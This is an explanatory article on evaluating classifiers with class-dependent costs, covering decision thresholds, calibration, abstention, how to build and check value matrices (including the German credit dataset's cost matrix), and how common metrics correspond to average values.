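# Class-dependent costs in classifier evaluation: valuing errors, correct decisions and abstentions

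## Classifiers, error counts and the option not to decide

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a trained computer program, that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter sorts emails, a bank's fraud detector sorts card payments, and a diagnostic model sorts patients or scans. A binary classifier has two classes. By convention, the positive class is the one people are looking for, such as fraud or disease, and the negative class is everything else.

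The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to run it on cases whose true classes are known and count how often it is right. This works well when all mistakes are about equally harmful, but a missed tumour and a needless biopsy do different amounts of harm. A classifier that refers doubtful cases to a doctor makes no mistakes on them, but it takes up the doctor's time. Evaluation with class-dependent costs assigns a value to each combination of decision (including abstaining) and true class, and compares classifiers by their average value.

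### Thresholds and the confusion matrix

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 for each case, which users read as the probability that the case is positive. Users turn that number into a decision by choosing a threshold, the predicted probability at which the decision changes. Suppose a model gives a child with stomach pain a 30% chance of appendicitis. The child goes home if the threshold is 50% and gets a scan if it is 20%, though the forecast is the same. The 2026 review *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, separates the choice of threshold from the question of whether the predicted probability is correct, two issues that writers on the subject often conflate.

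Once a threshold is set, every case with a known true class falls into one of four groups. A positive case that the classifier calls positive is a true positive, and one that it calls negative is a false negative, or miss. A negative case that it calls positive is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it calls negative is a true negative. The confusion matrix is the table of these four counts.

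For a real one, take a problem from early drug discovery. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2023), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, trained a neural network to recognise whether a molecule is chemically active against a particular protein. They converted its outputs into probabilities (how they did so comes below) and applied a threshold of 50% to 3,588 molecules that the network had not seen in training:

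| Decision | Truly active | Truly inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Call it active | 261 true positives | 73 false positives |
| Call it inactive | 65 false negatives | 3,189 true negatives |

They also ran the same network on the same molecules with a threshold of 1/21, just under 5%. The misses fell from 65 to 12 and the false alarms rose from 73 to 380. So the lower threshold finds 53 more active molecules and sends 307 more inactive ones down the pipeline. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an active molecule is worth and what it costs to follow up an inactive one, and neither figure is in the table.

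### Prevalence and calibration

Prevalence is the share of cases that belong to the positive class. Here 326 of the 3,588 molecules are active, so the prevalence is about 9%. The network classifies 96% of the molecules correctly, but a program that called every molecule inactive would classify 91% correctly without finding any of the active ones.

Prevalence also affects how likely a case is to be positive given the same evidence. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to adjust a predicted probability when a classifier moves to a population with a different prevalence, assuming that positive cases look the same in both populations and so do negative ones. The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are correct where half of all cases are positive, and it gives one case a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population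 where only 10% are positive, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The case's odds are therefore also divided by nine, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. Using the original 80% in the new population would lead to far too many alarms.

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability are positive. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. Dyrland and colleagues trained a second model on the molecules, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and outputs the fraction of them that vote "active". Molecules with an output of 0.5 had about a 75% chance of being active, and those with an output of 0.3 had about a 40% chance. A chemist who wanted to pursue every molecule with more than a 35% chance of being active, and who treated the outputs as probabilities, would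 wrongly discard the molecules with an output of 0.3.

To remedy this, Dyrland and colleagues treat the classifier's output like the result of a medical test. The probability that a patient with a positive flu test has flu can be estimated from how often people with that result turn out to have it. Similarly, they used molecules outside the training set to estimate how the chance of activity varied with the classifier's output, and read probabilities off the resulting curve. The training molecules would not have been suitable because the model's outputs on them already depend on the known answers.

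The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, lists four senses of calibration, from loose to strict. The loosest requires only that the average predicted risk match the average observed risk, so a model could meet it by giving half its patients a 10% risk and the other half 30% when everybody's risk is 20%. The sense defined above, which the review calls moderate calibration, is the one that matters for thresholds, because a threshold is applied to each predicted probability separately. Even a model that is calibrated in this sense may not be useful. If 9% of molecules are active, a model that gives every molecule a 9% chance of activity is well calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between them.

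### Classes are not decisions

So far, "call it active" has meant both a guess about a molecule and something to do with it. Decision theory distinguishes the two. Classes are the possible states of the world that one is unsure about, and decisions are the things one can do. In sorting pet photographs, they match one to one, since the classes are "cat" and "dog" and the decisions are to put the picture in the cat folder or the dog folder. Dyrland and colleagues point out that such a match is not typical. The number of decisions need not equal the number of classes. A clinician who suspects a disease chooses among several treatments, and a drug company can drop a compound, pursue it as it is, or modify it.

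The best decision does not have to match the most probable class. A patient with a 70% chance of a disease may be better off untreated if the only available treatment would badly harm a healthy person.

Separating probabilities from values also has a psychological benefit, according to Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2023) in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, a companion paper on comparing classifiers. It guards against letting probabilities influence values ("this class is rare, so finding it must be worth a lot") and against wishful thinking, in which values influence probabilities.

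Abstention is the clearest case of a decision with no matching class. A tumour is either malignant or benign, but a classifier can also assign no class and send the case down a default path, such as review by a specialist. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe rejection, the older name for abstention, as a "third decision" that expresses doubt. With abstention, the confusion matrix has three rows, one for each decision, but still only two columns, one for each class. If the chemists sent 80 doubtful molecules for another laboratory test, the extra row might hold 30 active and 50 inactive ones. The classifier's coverage, the share of cases on which it does not abstain, would then be 3,508 out of 3,588, or about 98%.

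*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a classifier may be in doubt, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, for instance because positive and negative cases have similar feature values. More training data may not help. If two patients have identical test results and only one is ill, data from more patients will not separate them. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. The distinction matters when setting the cost of abstention, because a predicted probability near the middle is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but can miss novelty. A model may give an extreme probability to a case unlike any it was trained on. The neural network in the drug example had this fault before the correction.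 The standard formula for turning its outputs into probabilities gave extreme values in regions where the corrected curve went back towards 50%.

### The rule for choosing

Write U(d, y) for the value of making decision d when the true class is y. The table of these numbers is the value matrix, with one row per decision and one column per class. Given a probability p(y) for each class, the expected utility of a decision is

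EU(d) = Σ p(y) × U(d, y), summed over the classes y.

For each decision, we multiply its value under each class by that class's probability and add up the products. We then choose the decision with the largest sum.

Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Now add a third decision, passing the payment to a human reviewer, and suppose that this costs the bank $5 overall whichever class is true. For a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud the sums are:

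| Decision | Value if fraudulent | Value if legitimate | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −$1,000 | +$20 | −$31 |
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 | −$18 |
| Send to a reviewer | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Approving the payment is the worst of the three options, even though the payment is 95% likely to be legitimate. The bank should refuse it if no reviewer is available. For a $100 payment with the same 5% chance of fraud, approving has an expected utility of −$3.10, which is higher than that of either review or refusal. The values can change from case to case while the classifier and its probabilities stay the same.

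Dollars can measure value here because $1,000 is a small sum to a bank. For a person, the value of money grows more slowly than the amount, so the entries would need adjusting.

Dyrland and colleagues justify this rule with a classic result of decision theory. Anyone whose choices meet certain basic requirements of rationality must be choosing as though to maximise expected utility, for some set of values. The result does not specify those values. A more practical reason to use the rule is that, if the probabilities are calibrated, no other way of acting on them gives a higher average value over many cases. This guarantee does not hold if the probabilities are bad.

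With two classes and two decisions the rule boils down to a threshold. Let F be what a false positive loses compared with a true negative, and M what a miss loses compared with a true positive. Calling a case positive is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the case is positive. Rearranged, that is

p > F / (F + M).

For the $1,000 payment, F is $40 and M is $1,020, so the bank should prefer refusing it to approving it once the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%. For the $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%.

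If F and M are equal, the threshold is one half, and the rule is to pick the more probable class. The same holds with more classes. If every correct answer is worth a and every wrong one b, with a greater than b, naming class i has an expected utility of b + (a − b) × p(i), which is largest for the most probable class. The general rule therefore reduces to picking the most probable class when all errors cost the same. Like any other threshold, this rule rests on an assumption about costs, although it is often presented as the neutral choice.

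Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which treats all errors as equally costly, and so in effect use a threshold of 0.5. A common way to shift the threshold is to duplicate or discard training examples to change the class proportions. Elkan argued that this has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommended training on the original data and then applying the costs to the predicted probabilities.

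Thresholds can end up in surprising places. In one of their scenarios Dyrland and colleagues made it worth 10 to discard an inactive molecule and 1 to pursue an active one, with a loss of 10 for pursuing an inactive molecule and nothing either way for discarding an active one. F is then 20 and M is 1, which gives a threshold of 20/21, or about 95%. But the corrected probabilities never went above 93% for either model. No molecule ever qualified, and the best policy was to discard all 3,588 of them, the 326 active ones included. With those values there is no point in running either classifier. (The threshold of 1/21 from earlier comes from values that make a miss, rather than a false alarm, the expensive error.)

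### A short history

C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, set out most of this in a 1957 paper on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow gave a machine that reads c different characters c + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one for rejection, and assigned a loss to every pairing of decision and true character. The loss had to be greater for misreading a character than for rejecting it, and greater for rejecting it than for reading it correctly. Different misreadings could have different losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. Chow described these losses as negative utility and designed the machine to minimize the expected loss.

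Chow's 1970 paper, written at IBM, studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Rejecting more characters removes errors, but seldom one for one, because some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly. Each further cut in errors requires more rejections than the last. Hendrickx and colleagues date the study of the reject option to this period, though the option had already appeared by 1957.

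Elkan's 2001 paper restated cost-sensitive decisions for machine learning, using a cost matrix with one row per predicted class and therefore no row for abstaining. Evaluation in practice has been slower to account for costs. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from the machine-learning conferences ICML, FAccT and CHIL. Most of the evaluations they found either fixed a single threshold or assessed only the top K cases, those with the highest model scores.

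## Writing down the value matrix and checking it

The expected-utility rule needs a value matrix, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one down. A popular practice dataset from the 1990s comes with a cost matrix that contains an accounting mistake, and software tutorials still use it.

### Filling in the cells

The first job is to list the classes and the decisions, which should be things that somebody will actually do. Dyrland and colleagues tell a story about a factory whose electronic components are either short-lived or long-lasting. Short-lived components give more power and suit expensive devices, while long-lasting ones go into cheaper devices. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking, so the factory uses a classifier. Its net gain per component is:

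| Decision | Truly short-lived | Truly long-lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Fit into expensive device | +$165 | −$35 |
| Fit into cheaper device | −$335 | +$15 |

If the factory could also send a doubtful component for a longer test, the table would have a third row. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes such a row for cases a classifier assigns to an "unknown" class.

Every cell must measure a gain or loss from the same baseline. Elkan recommends using the decision-maker's position just before the decision, which for the factory is an unused component on the bench. A cell is positive if the factory ends up better off than that and negative if worse off. Elkan also recommends writing down benefits instead of costs, because this baseline then comes naturally. People who think in costs tend to enter a zero for every correct decision, and those zeros may be measured from different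 baselines.

Then each cell needs tracing to its consequences. The −$335 in the factory's table is an average. A short-lived component in the wrong device usually breaks it, but not always, and most of the affected customers want a refund, but not all. The story doesn't give the breakdown, so here is an invented one that fits. Suppose the sale brings in $15, as it would with the right component, 80% of the devices break, 70% of their owners make a claim, and a claim costs $625 on average. The cell is then

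15 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 625 = −335.

Follow-up tests also affect the values in the matrix. A false alarm in medical screening often leads to a second test that clears the patient, so the false-alarm cell combines the burden of that test with the harm to the few patients it fails to clear. If the hospital switches to a better second test, false alarms do less harm, and the matrix needs updating even though the classifier is the same.

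When the sums are large for the person concerned, one should average values rather than amounts of money. *Utilities* (2025), a chapter of an online course, describes a coin toss that wins $11,000 or loses $10,000. The average is a gain of $500. For someone who owns $20,000, the chapter suggests valuing a gain of x dollars at 20,000 × ln(1 + x/20,000), which makes the win worth about 8,765 and the loss about −13,863. The average value is then −2,549, so the person should turn the bet down. The logarithm is only one reasonable choice, and the chapter stresses that no formula relates money to value for everyone. For consequences such as pain or lost years of life, the values usually have to come from asking people.

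### Two conditions and a threshold

Elkan calls a binary cost matrix reasonable if, for each true class, the wrong label costs more than the right one. A completed binary value matrix therefore passes a quick check if the correct decision has the higher value in each column. The factory's table passes, since 165 is more than −335 and 15 is more than −35.

If one column fails its condition, one decision is at least as good as the other whatever the true class, and there is no point in running a classifier. Perello Nieto gives an example in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* in which predicting class 1 costs 0 when class 1 is true and 0.4 when class 2 is true, while predicting class 2 costs 1 and 0.5, so predicting class 1 costs less in both cases. Elkan says that the row for the worse decision dominates the other row, because its costs are at least as high everywhere. A matrix that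 meets both conditions has no such row. If both columns fail, a case Elkan leaves to the reader, every wrong label is better than the right one, probably because somebody has swapped the row names.

With three or more decisions, comparing the rows in pairs can miss a useless one. *Making decisions* (2025), from the same course as *Utilities*, has a company choosing one of three advertisements for each user of its app. The company doesn't know the user's income. Its revenue per user per minute is:

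| Advertisement | Income up to $50,000 | Income above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$1 | +$3 |
| B | +$2 | +$2 |
| C | +$3 | −$1 |

C is best when the chance of a high income is below 25%, A is best when it is above 75%, and B is best in between. Suppose instead that B earned only $0.90 from everyone. It would still beat A on low-income users and C on high-income users, so neither A's row nor C's would be better than B's in both columns. But whatever the probability, either A or C has an expected revenue of at least $1, so the company should never show B. Checking a matrix with more than two decisions therefore also requires computing the best decision across the whole range of probabilities, to see whether any row is never the best.

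The threshold for a binary classifier follows from the same four cells. Write 1 for positive and 0 for negative, so that U(1, 0) is the value of calling a negative case positive. If the case has probability p of being positive, calling it positive is better when

p × U(1, 1) + (1 − p) × U(1, 0) > p × U(0, 1) + (1 − p) × U(0, 0).

Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives

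p × [U(1, 1) − U(0, 1)] > (1 − p) × [U(0, 0) − U(1, 0)].

The first bracket is M, the loss from a miss, and the second is F, the loss from a false alarm. Elkan's threshold, F / (F + M), is therefore

p* = [U(0, 0) − U(1, 0)] / [U(0, 0) − U(1, 0) + U(1, 1) − U(0, 1)].

The two conditions are equivalent to F and M both being positive, which puts the threshold strictly between 0 and 1. In the factory, with short-lived components as the positive class, F is 15 + 35 = 50 and M is 165 + 335 = 500. The threshold is 50/550, or about 9%, so a component with a 10% chance of being short-lived should go into the expensive device.

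Leaving out the values of correct decisions shifts the threshold. In another of Perello Nieto's examples, a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, a true positive gains 5 and a true negative gains 1. The threshold is 2/17, or about 12%. Counting only the errors would give 1/11, or about 9%.

### The German credit matrix

The dataset with the faulty matrix describes 1,000 people who applied to a German bank for a loan. Of these, 700 are "good", meaning that they repay, and 300 are "bad". It became widely known through Statlog, a project of the early 1990s that compared classification methods. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, tells users that this one requires a cost matrix, on the grounds that accepting a bad customer is worse than turning away a good one. The costs are:

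| Decision | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

The matrix passes the column check, but Elkan objected that it makes no economic sense. A bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two cells in the top row should be equal. Elkan reconstructed the reasoning behind the mistake. Correct decisions seem to cost nothing, so they get zeros. Approving a bad customer loses the 5 units lent. Refusing a good customer forgoes a profit of 1, which is entered as a cost. The mistake is to use two baselines, since the 5 is measured from the bank's position before the decision and the 1 from the position it would have reached by approving the loan.

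Elkan shows that the Statlog matrix gives the wrong totals. Suppose a bank has one customer of each of the four kinds. It earns 1 from the good customer it approves, loses 5 on the bad one it approves, and neither gains nor loses on the two it refuses, for a net loss of 4. If all four customers were good and the bank approved them all, it would gain 4. The second situation is better by 8, whatever baseline is used. The Statlog matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0 for the two situations, a difference of only 6.

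Elkan doesn't print a corrected matrix, but these figures imply one. As benefits measured from the bank's position before the decision, the cells are:

| Decision | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the loan | −5 | +1 |

Both matrices lead to the same lending decisions. In the original, F is 1 and M is 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. In the corrected matrix, F is 1 − 0 and M is 0 − (−5), so the threshold is again 1/6. It stays the same because the correction only reverses the signs and then adds 1 to both cells in the "would repay" column. The added 1 also explains the missing 2 in Elkan's example, since the second situation has four good customers and the first has two. Elkan is right about the accounting, but the mistake does no harm if the bank uses the matrix only to decide whom to lend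 to.

Two cells in a row can differ for good reasons. In Elkan's card-payment example, the two cells for refusing a payment differ because refusing a fraudulent payment stops a fraud, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer. The equal cells in the loan example rest on the assumption that only the loan's cash flow counts, but refused borrowers might also take their savings elsewhere, which would cost the bank money.

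Matrices can also be misread because their layouts differ. UCI's has a row for each true class and a column for each prediction, whereas Elkan's has a row for each prediction. Someone who copied UCI's table and read its rows as decisions would assign a cost of 5 to refusing a good customer and 1 to approving a bad one. The threshold would become 5/6, and the bank would lend to people who were more likely than not to default. The column check doesn't catch this mistake because the transposed matrix also passes.

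The current documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes a worked example on the same data, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. It cites Elkan's paper but keeps the Statlog numbers as gains of 0, −1, −5 and 0, and doesn't mention the objection. A comment in the code cites Elkan's formula for a theoretical threshold of 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. The ratio of the two costs, 1 to 5, is the threshold in odds, which is a probability of 1/6. The error doesn't affect the example's results, because the example finds its threshold by trying many of them on the data. The tutorial for the R package mlr gives the correct threshold, 0.1667, and notes that Elkan considers the matrix unreasonable.

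Those results show why the baseline matters. In the run printed with version 1.7, scikit-learn's model had a total gain of −232 on the test applicants with the default threshold of 50%, and −134 after tuning. The example describes this as an improvement by almost a factor of 2, a ratio that depends entirely on where the zero is. The test set is a quarter of the data, so it has 250 applicants, 175 of them good. Adding 1 for each good applicant converts the totals to the corrected matrix, which gives −57 before tuning and +41 after. A bank using the untuned model would have done better to refuse everybody and end up at 0, whereas with tuning it makes a profit.

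The tuned threshold was 0.02, far below 1/6. If the model were well calibrated and the dataset large, the two values should nearly agree, so the gap suggests poor calibration, chance in a small sample, or both. mlr's tuning of a simpler model, a logistic regression, gave 0.106.

A common baseline doesn't determine the other values. Penn State's *Cost-Profit Consideration*, a page from a statistics course, assumes for the same data that a repaid loan earns 35% of the amount over five years, that a default loses all of it, and that a refusal is worth 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. F is then 0.35 and M is 1, so the threshold is about 26% instead of the 17% under Statlog's values. An applicant with a 20% chance of default gets a loan under Penn State's values but not under Statlog's.

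Because the cells share a baseline, Penn State can also calculate whether lending to everyone would be profitable. With 70% good applicants, the expected profit per mark lent is 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.055, a loss of 5.5% of the money lent, or 176 marks on an average loan of 3,200. This doesn't show that the bank's actual lending was unprofitable, because the sample heavily overrepresents bad loans, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data. With Penn State's values, lending to everyone is profitable whenever fewer than 26% of applicants default.

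### Changes that leave the decisions alone

Some changes to a value matrix don't affect which decision is best. Multiplying every cell by the same positive number only changes the unit, as from dollars to cents, and adding the same number to every cell only moves the zero. Dyrland and colleagues add 335 to each of the factory's values and interpret the results as months of life expectancy for patients with one of two kinds of tumour. Patients can expect 500 or 350 months with the right treatment, depending on the tumour, and 0 or 300 with the wrong one. The threshold for choosing the first treatment is still 1/11.

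The change that turned the Statlog matrix into the corrected one is less obvious. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that adding a constant to every value in one column, that is, for one true class, leaves the best decision unchanged. Suppose the government pays the factory $20 for every long-lasting component it makes, whichever device the component ends up in. The subsidy adds $20 × (1 − p) to the expected utility of both decisions, so their order stays the same and the factory has no reason to fit any component differently.

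The same goes for comparing classifiers by their average value, if they are tested on the same cases. Each classifier's average rises by $20 times the share of long-lasting components, which is the same for all of them. If one classifier's test set had a larger share of long-lasting components than another's, the subsidy would give it an undeserved advantage.

Adding a constant to a row does change decisions. If the government paid $20 for every expensive device instead, F would fall from 50 to 30, M would rise from 500 to 520, and the threshold would drop from 9.1% to 5.5%. Multiplying a single column also changes decisions. Doubling both values for short-lived components doubles M and lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 4.8%. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the cost of a miss has the same effect as doubling the share of positive cases.

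These rules let us simplify any binary matrix. Ling and Sheng subtract the cost of the correct decision from each column, so that only the errors have a cost. For the factory, that leaves 500 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) also divides by the sum of the two error costs. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, where c is Elkan's threshold, here 1/11. The paper proves that a classifier's expected cost under the original matrix is always a × (its expected cost under the simple one) + b, with the same a and b for every classifier. If the matrix meets Elkan's two conditions, a is positive, so the classifiers rank in the same order under both matrices.

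### How many numbers are left

A binary matrix has four cells. A constant can be added freely to each of the two columns, which removes two numbers, and the choice of unit removes a third. The one free number left can be expressed as the threshold or as the ratio of F to M. In general, a matrix with D decisions and K classes has D × K − K − 1 free numbers.

For three decisions and two classes, this gives 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 values to supply. In the advertising example, subtracting B's row from all three rows leaves zeros for B, −3 and +1 for A, and +1 and −3 for C. The unit is arbitrary, so one of the four remaining numbers can be scaled to a magnitude of 1, which leaves three. Adding an abstention row to a binary classifier's matrix also makes three decisions and two classes, so the number of values to supply rises from one to three.

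The advertising company can choose the best advertisement for each user with only two numbers, the thresholds of 25% and 75%. It needs the third number to compare classifiers. Suppose A's loss and gain relative to B doubled to −6 and +2. The thresholds would stay the same, but wrongly showing A to a low-income user would lose 6 compared with B, while wrongly showing C to a high-income user would still lose 3. A classifier prone to the first mistake could then drop below one prone to the second in the ranking.

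Dyrland and colleagues count two free numbers for the binary case, because any constant they add must be the same for all four cells. They set the best cell to 1 and the worst to 0, which leaves two cells to fill in. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part I* (2015) also starts with two free numbers but reduces them to one by assuming that correct decisions cost nothing. By Ling and Sheng's argument, that assumption isn't needed. Elkan says the matrix has two degrees of freedom, but essentially only one affects decisions.

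Two matrices that Dyrland and colleagues would count as different show the effect of the second number. In the first, every correct decision is worth 1 and every error 0, so the average value is just accuracy. In the second, calling a case positive is worth 1 if that is right and 0 if it is wrong, and calling it negative is worth 0.5 either way. F equals M in each matrix, so both have a threshold of 50%, and both rank any set of classifiers in the same order on a shared test set. Dyrland and colleagues' own algebra leads to the same conclusion. When they compare classifiers on one test set, they move every term that depends only on the class frequencies into a constant. This leaves a weight on the true positives and a weight on the true negatives, multiplied by a scale factor that they are free to choose, so only the ratio of the weights matters.

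The second number matters when the mix of classes changes. A bank comparing the profits of two branches, one with more reliable applicants, needs to know what a good applicant is worth as well as what a mistake costs. It needs only the ratio to choose a classifier for a single branch.

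## Comparing classifiers by average value

To find a classifier's average value, take the share of test cases in each cell of its confusion matrix, multiply it by the value of the same cell in the value matrix, and add up the products:

average value = Σ C(d, y) × U(d, y), summed over all decisions d and classes y,

where C(d, y) is the share of cases that belong to class y and receive decision d. Dyrland and colleagues call this the utility yield. With the signs reversed it is the expected cost, and lower is better. If the classifier can abstain, the sum has an extra term for each class.

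### The factory's two classifiers

The factory that sorts electronic components has to choose between two classifiers, A and B. Half of the test components are short-lived.

| Decision and true class | Value | Share under A | Share under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive device, truly short-lived | +$165 | 35% | 32% |
| Expensive device, truly long-lasting | −$35 | 23% | 7% |
| Cheaper device, truly short-lived | −$335 | 15% | 18% |
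| Cheaper device, truly long-lasting | +$15 | 27% | 43% |

The sums are:

A: 57.75 − 8.05 − 50.25 + 4.05 = +3.50

B: 52.80 − 2.45 − 60.30 + 6.45 = −3.50

So A earns $3.50 per component and B loses $3.50. Yet B has an accuracy of 0.75 against A's 0.62, and an F1 score (explained below) of 0.77 against 0.59. In the story, the developers recommend B because of numbers like these. The manager distrusts them, runs both classifiers on parallel production lines for a trial period, and discovers that B loses money, which the calculation above would have shown without a trial.

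Per 100 components, B makes 16 fewer false alarms than A (long-lasting components in expensive devices) and 3 more misses (short-lived components in cheaper ones). At $50 per false alarm and $500 per miss, B saves $800 on false alarms but loses $1,500 on misses. The net loss of $700 per 100 components accounts for the $7 difference per component.

A is better than B whenever a miss costs more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much as a false alarm. Dyrland and colleagues also try a second set of values, under which mistakes about short-lived components still cost more, but B earns $7.30 and A only $4.70. The factory therefore needs to know which error is worse and roughly how much worse.

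### When the mix of classes changes

The average value can be split into what the classifier does with each class and how common each class is. Write P(y) for the share of cases in class y, and R(d | y) for the share of that class that receives decision d. Then

average value = Σ P(y) × [Σ R(d | y) × U(d, y)],

where the inner sum runs over decisions and the outer one over classes.

A recognises 70% of short-lived components and 54% of long-lasting ones, so it earns an average of 0.70 × 165 − 0.30 × 335 = $15 on each short-lived component and 0.54 × 15 − 0.46 × 35 = −$8 on each long-lasting one. B recognises 64% and 86%, so it earns −$15 and $8. If a share p of the components is short-lived, A earns an average of 23p − 8 dollars per component and B earns 8 − 23p. A is better only when p exceeds 8/23, or about 35%.

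The split is useful because test sets often have a different mix of classes from the one the classifier will meet in use. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends taking the rates from the test data and the class shares from the intended use, which avoids discarding or duplicating test cases to get the right mix. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe an equivalent calculation for medical models that weights each test case by its class's share in use divided by that class's share in the test set. If only 20% of the factory's future components will be short-lived, each short-lived test component counts as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of a component and each long-lasting one as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A then loses $3.40 per component and B earns $3.40.

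Like Elkan's adjustment of probabilities, this assumes that the features of each class have the same distribution in both places. The assumption is plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and only the frequency of the disease varies. It would fail if the factory switched to a supplier whose short-lived components were harder to recognise, because the rates would change along with the shares. The classifier's probabilities should also be adjusted to the new prevalence, which changes the rates because some cases then cross the threshold. The steps are, in order, to adjust the probabilities, recompute the rates and weight them by the new shares.

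Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured what happens without such a correction. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them first on sets with equal class sizes, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Between the two tests, accuracy differed by up to 0.18, F1 by up to 0.46 and the Matthews coefficient by up to 0.32. An expected cost calculated from the first test's rates and the second test's prevalences reliably predicted the second result, even when the prevalences were slightly off. Godau and colleagues drew the unbalanced test sets from the same pool of images, so each class looked the same in both tests. They also gave all errors equal costs, so the experiment supports the correction for prevalence but doesn't test unequal values.

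### Would no classifier be better?

The factory could also do without a classifier and fit every component into the same kind of device. Dyrland and colleagues don't consider this, but the value matrix gives the answer:

| Average value per component | 10% short-lived | 20% short-lived | 50% short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | −$5.70 | −$3.40 | +$3.50 |
| Classifier B | +$5.70 | +$3.40 | −$3.50 |
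| All into expensive devices | −$15.00 | +$5.00 | +$65.00 |
| All into cheaper devices | −$20.00 | −$55.00 | −$160.00 |

In the story, where half the components are short-lived, the manager picks A and earns $3.50 per component. Fitting every component into an expensive device would have earned $65. A is not the best option at any prevalence, because whenever it earns more than B, using only expensive devices earns more than either. B is worth using when between about 2% and 19% of components are short-lived. The story still shows that choosing between two classifiers by accuracy can lead to the wrong one, although the manager should have used neither as it stood.

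Ferrer's normalised expected cost divides the classifier's expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input and always makes the same decision. A value above 1 means the classifier does worse than that system. In the story, a perfect classifier would earn $90 per component. Measured as shortfalls from that amount, the expected costs are $86.50 for A, $93.50 for B and $25 for always choosing the expensive device. The normalised costs are therefore 3.46 for A and 3.74 for B.

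Ferrer notes that a binary classifier with a well-chosen threshold never scores above 1, because an extreme threshold puts every case in one class and so reproduces the system that ignores its input. A's score of 3.46 therefore suggests a problem in how A turns its outputs into decisions. If A and B output probabilities and applied a threshold of 50%, lowering it to the factory's best threshold of 1/11 might make either of them useful.

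Like any ratio of costs, this one depends on the baseline. Setting the cost of correct decisions to zero removes the ambiguity.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, prefer a scale from 0, for getting every case wrong, to 1, for getting every case right. Their weighted accuracy gives each positive case weight w and each negative case weight 1 − w, where w is the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. For the factory, w is 10/11, and A scores 0.69 and B 0.66, the same order as by average value. Always choosing the expensive device scores 0.91, so 0.69 is worse than it looks. Anyone reporting weighted accuracy should report this baseline too.

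### Which common metrics are average values?

Some familiar metrics are average values under a particular matrix, so using one of them amounts to adopting its matrix.

Accuracy is an average value computed with a matrix that assigns all errors the same cost. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT. They object that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

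Recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier finds, also qualifies on a given test set. In its matrix a true positive is worth 1 and everything else 0. False alarms carry no penalty, so the best policy under this matrix is to call every case positive. Specificity, the share of negative cases that the classifier recognises, has a matrix in which only true negatives have value, so the best policy is to call every case negative. Both metrics pass the test of Dyrland and colleagues for a legitimate metric, but hardly anyone values outcomes in either of these ways.

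Net benefit, a metric from medicine, is the share of all cases that are true positives minus the share that are false positives, with the second share multiplied by the odds of the threshold. It is average value measured relative to calling every case negative, in units of the loss from a miss. The factory's threshold of 1/11 has odds of 1 to 10, so A has a net benefit of 0.35 − 0.23/10 = 0.327 and B has 0.313. The difference of 0.014, times $500, is the same $7 as before.

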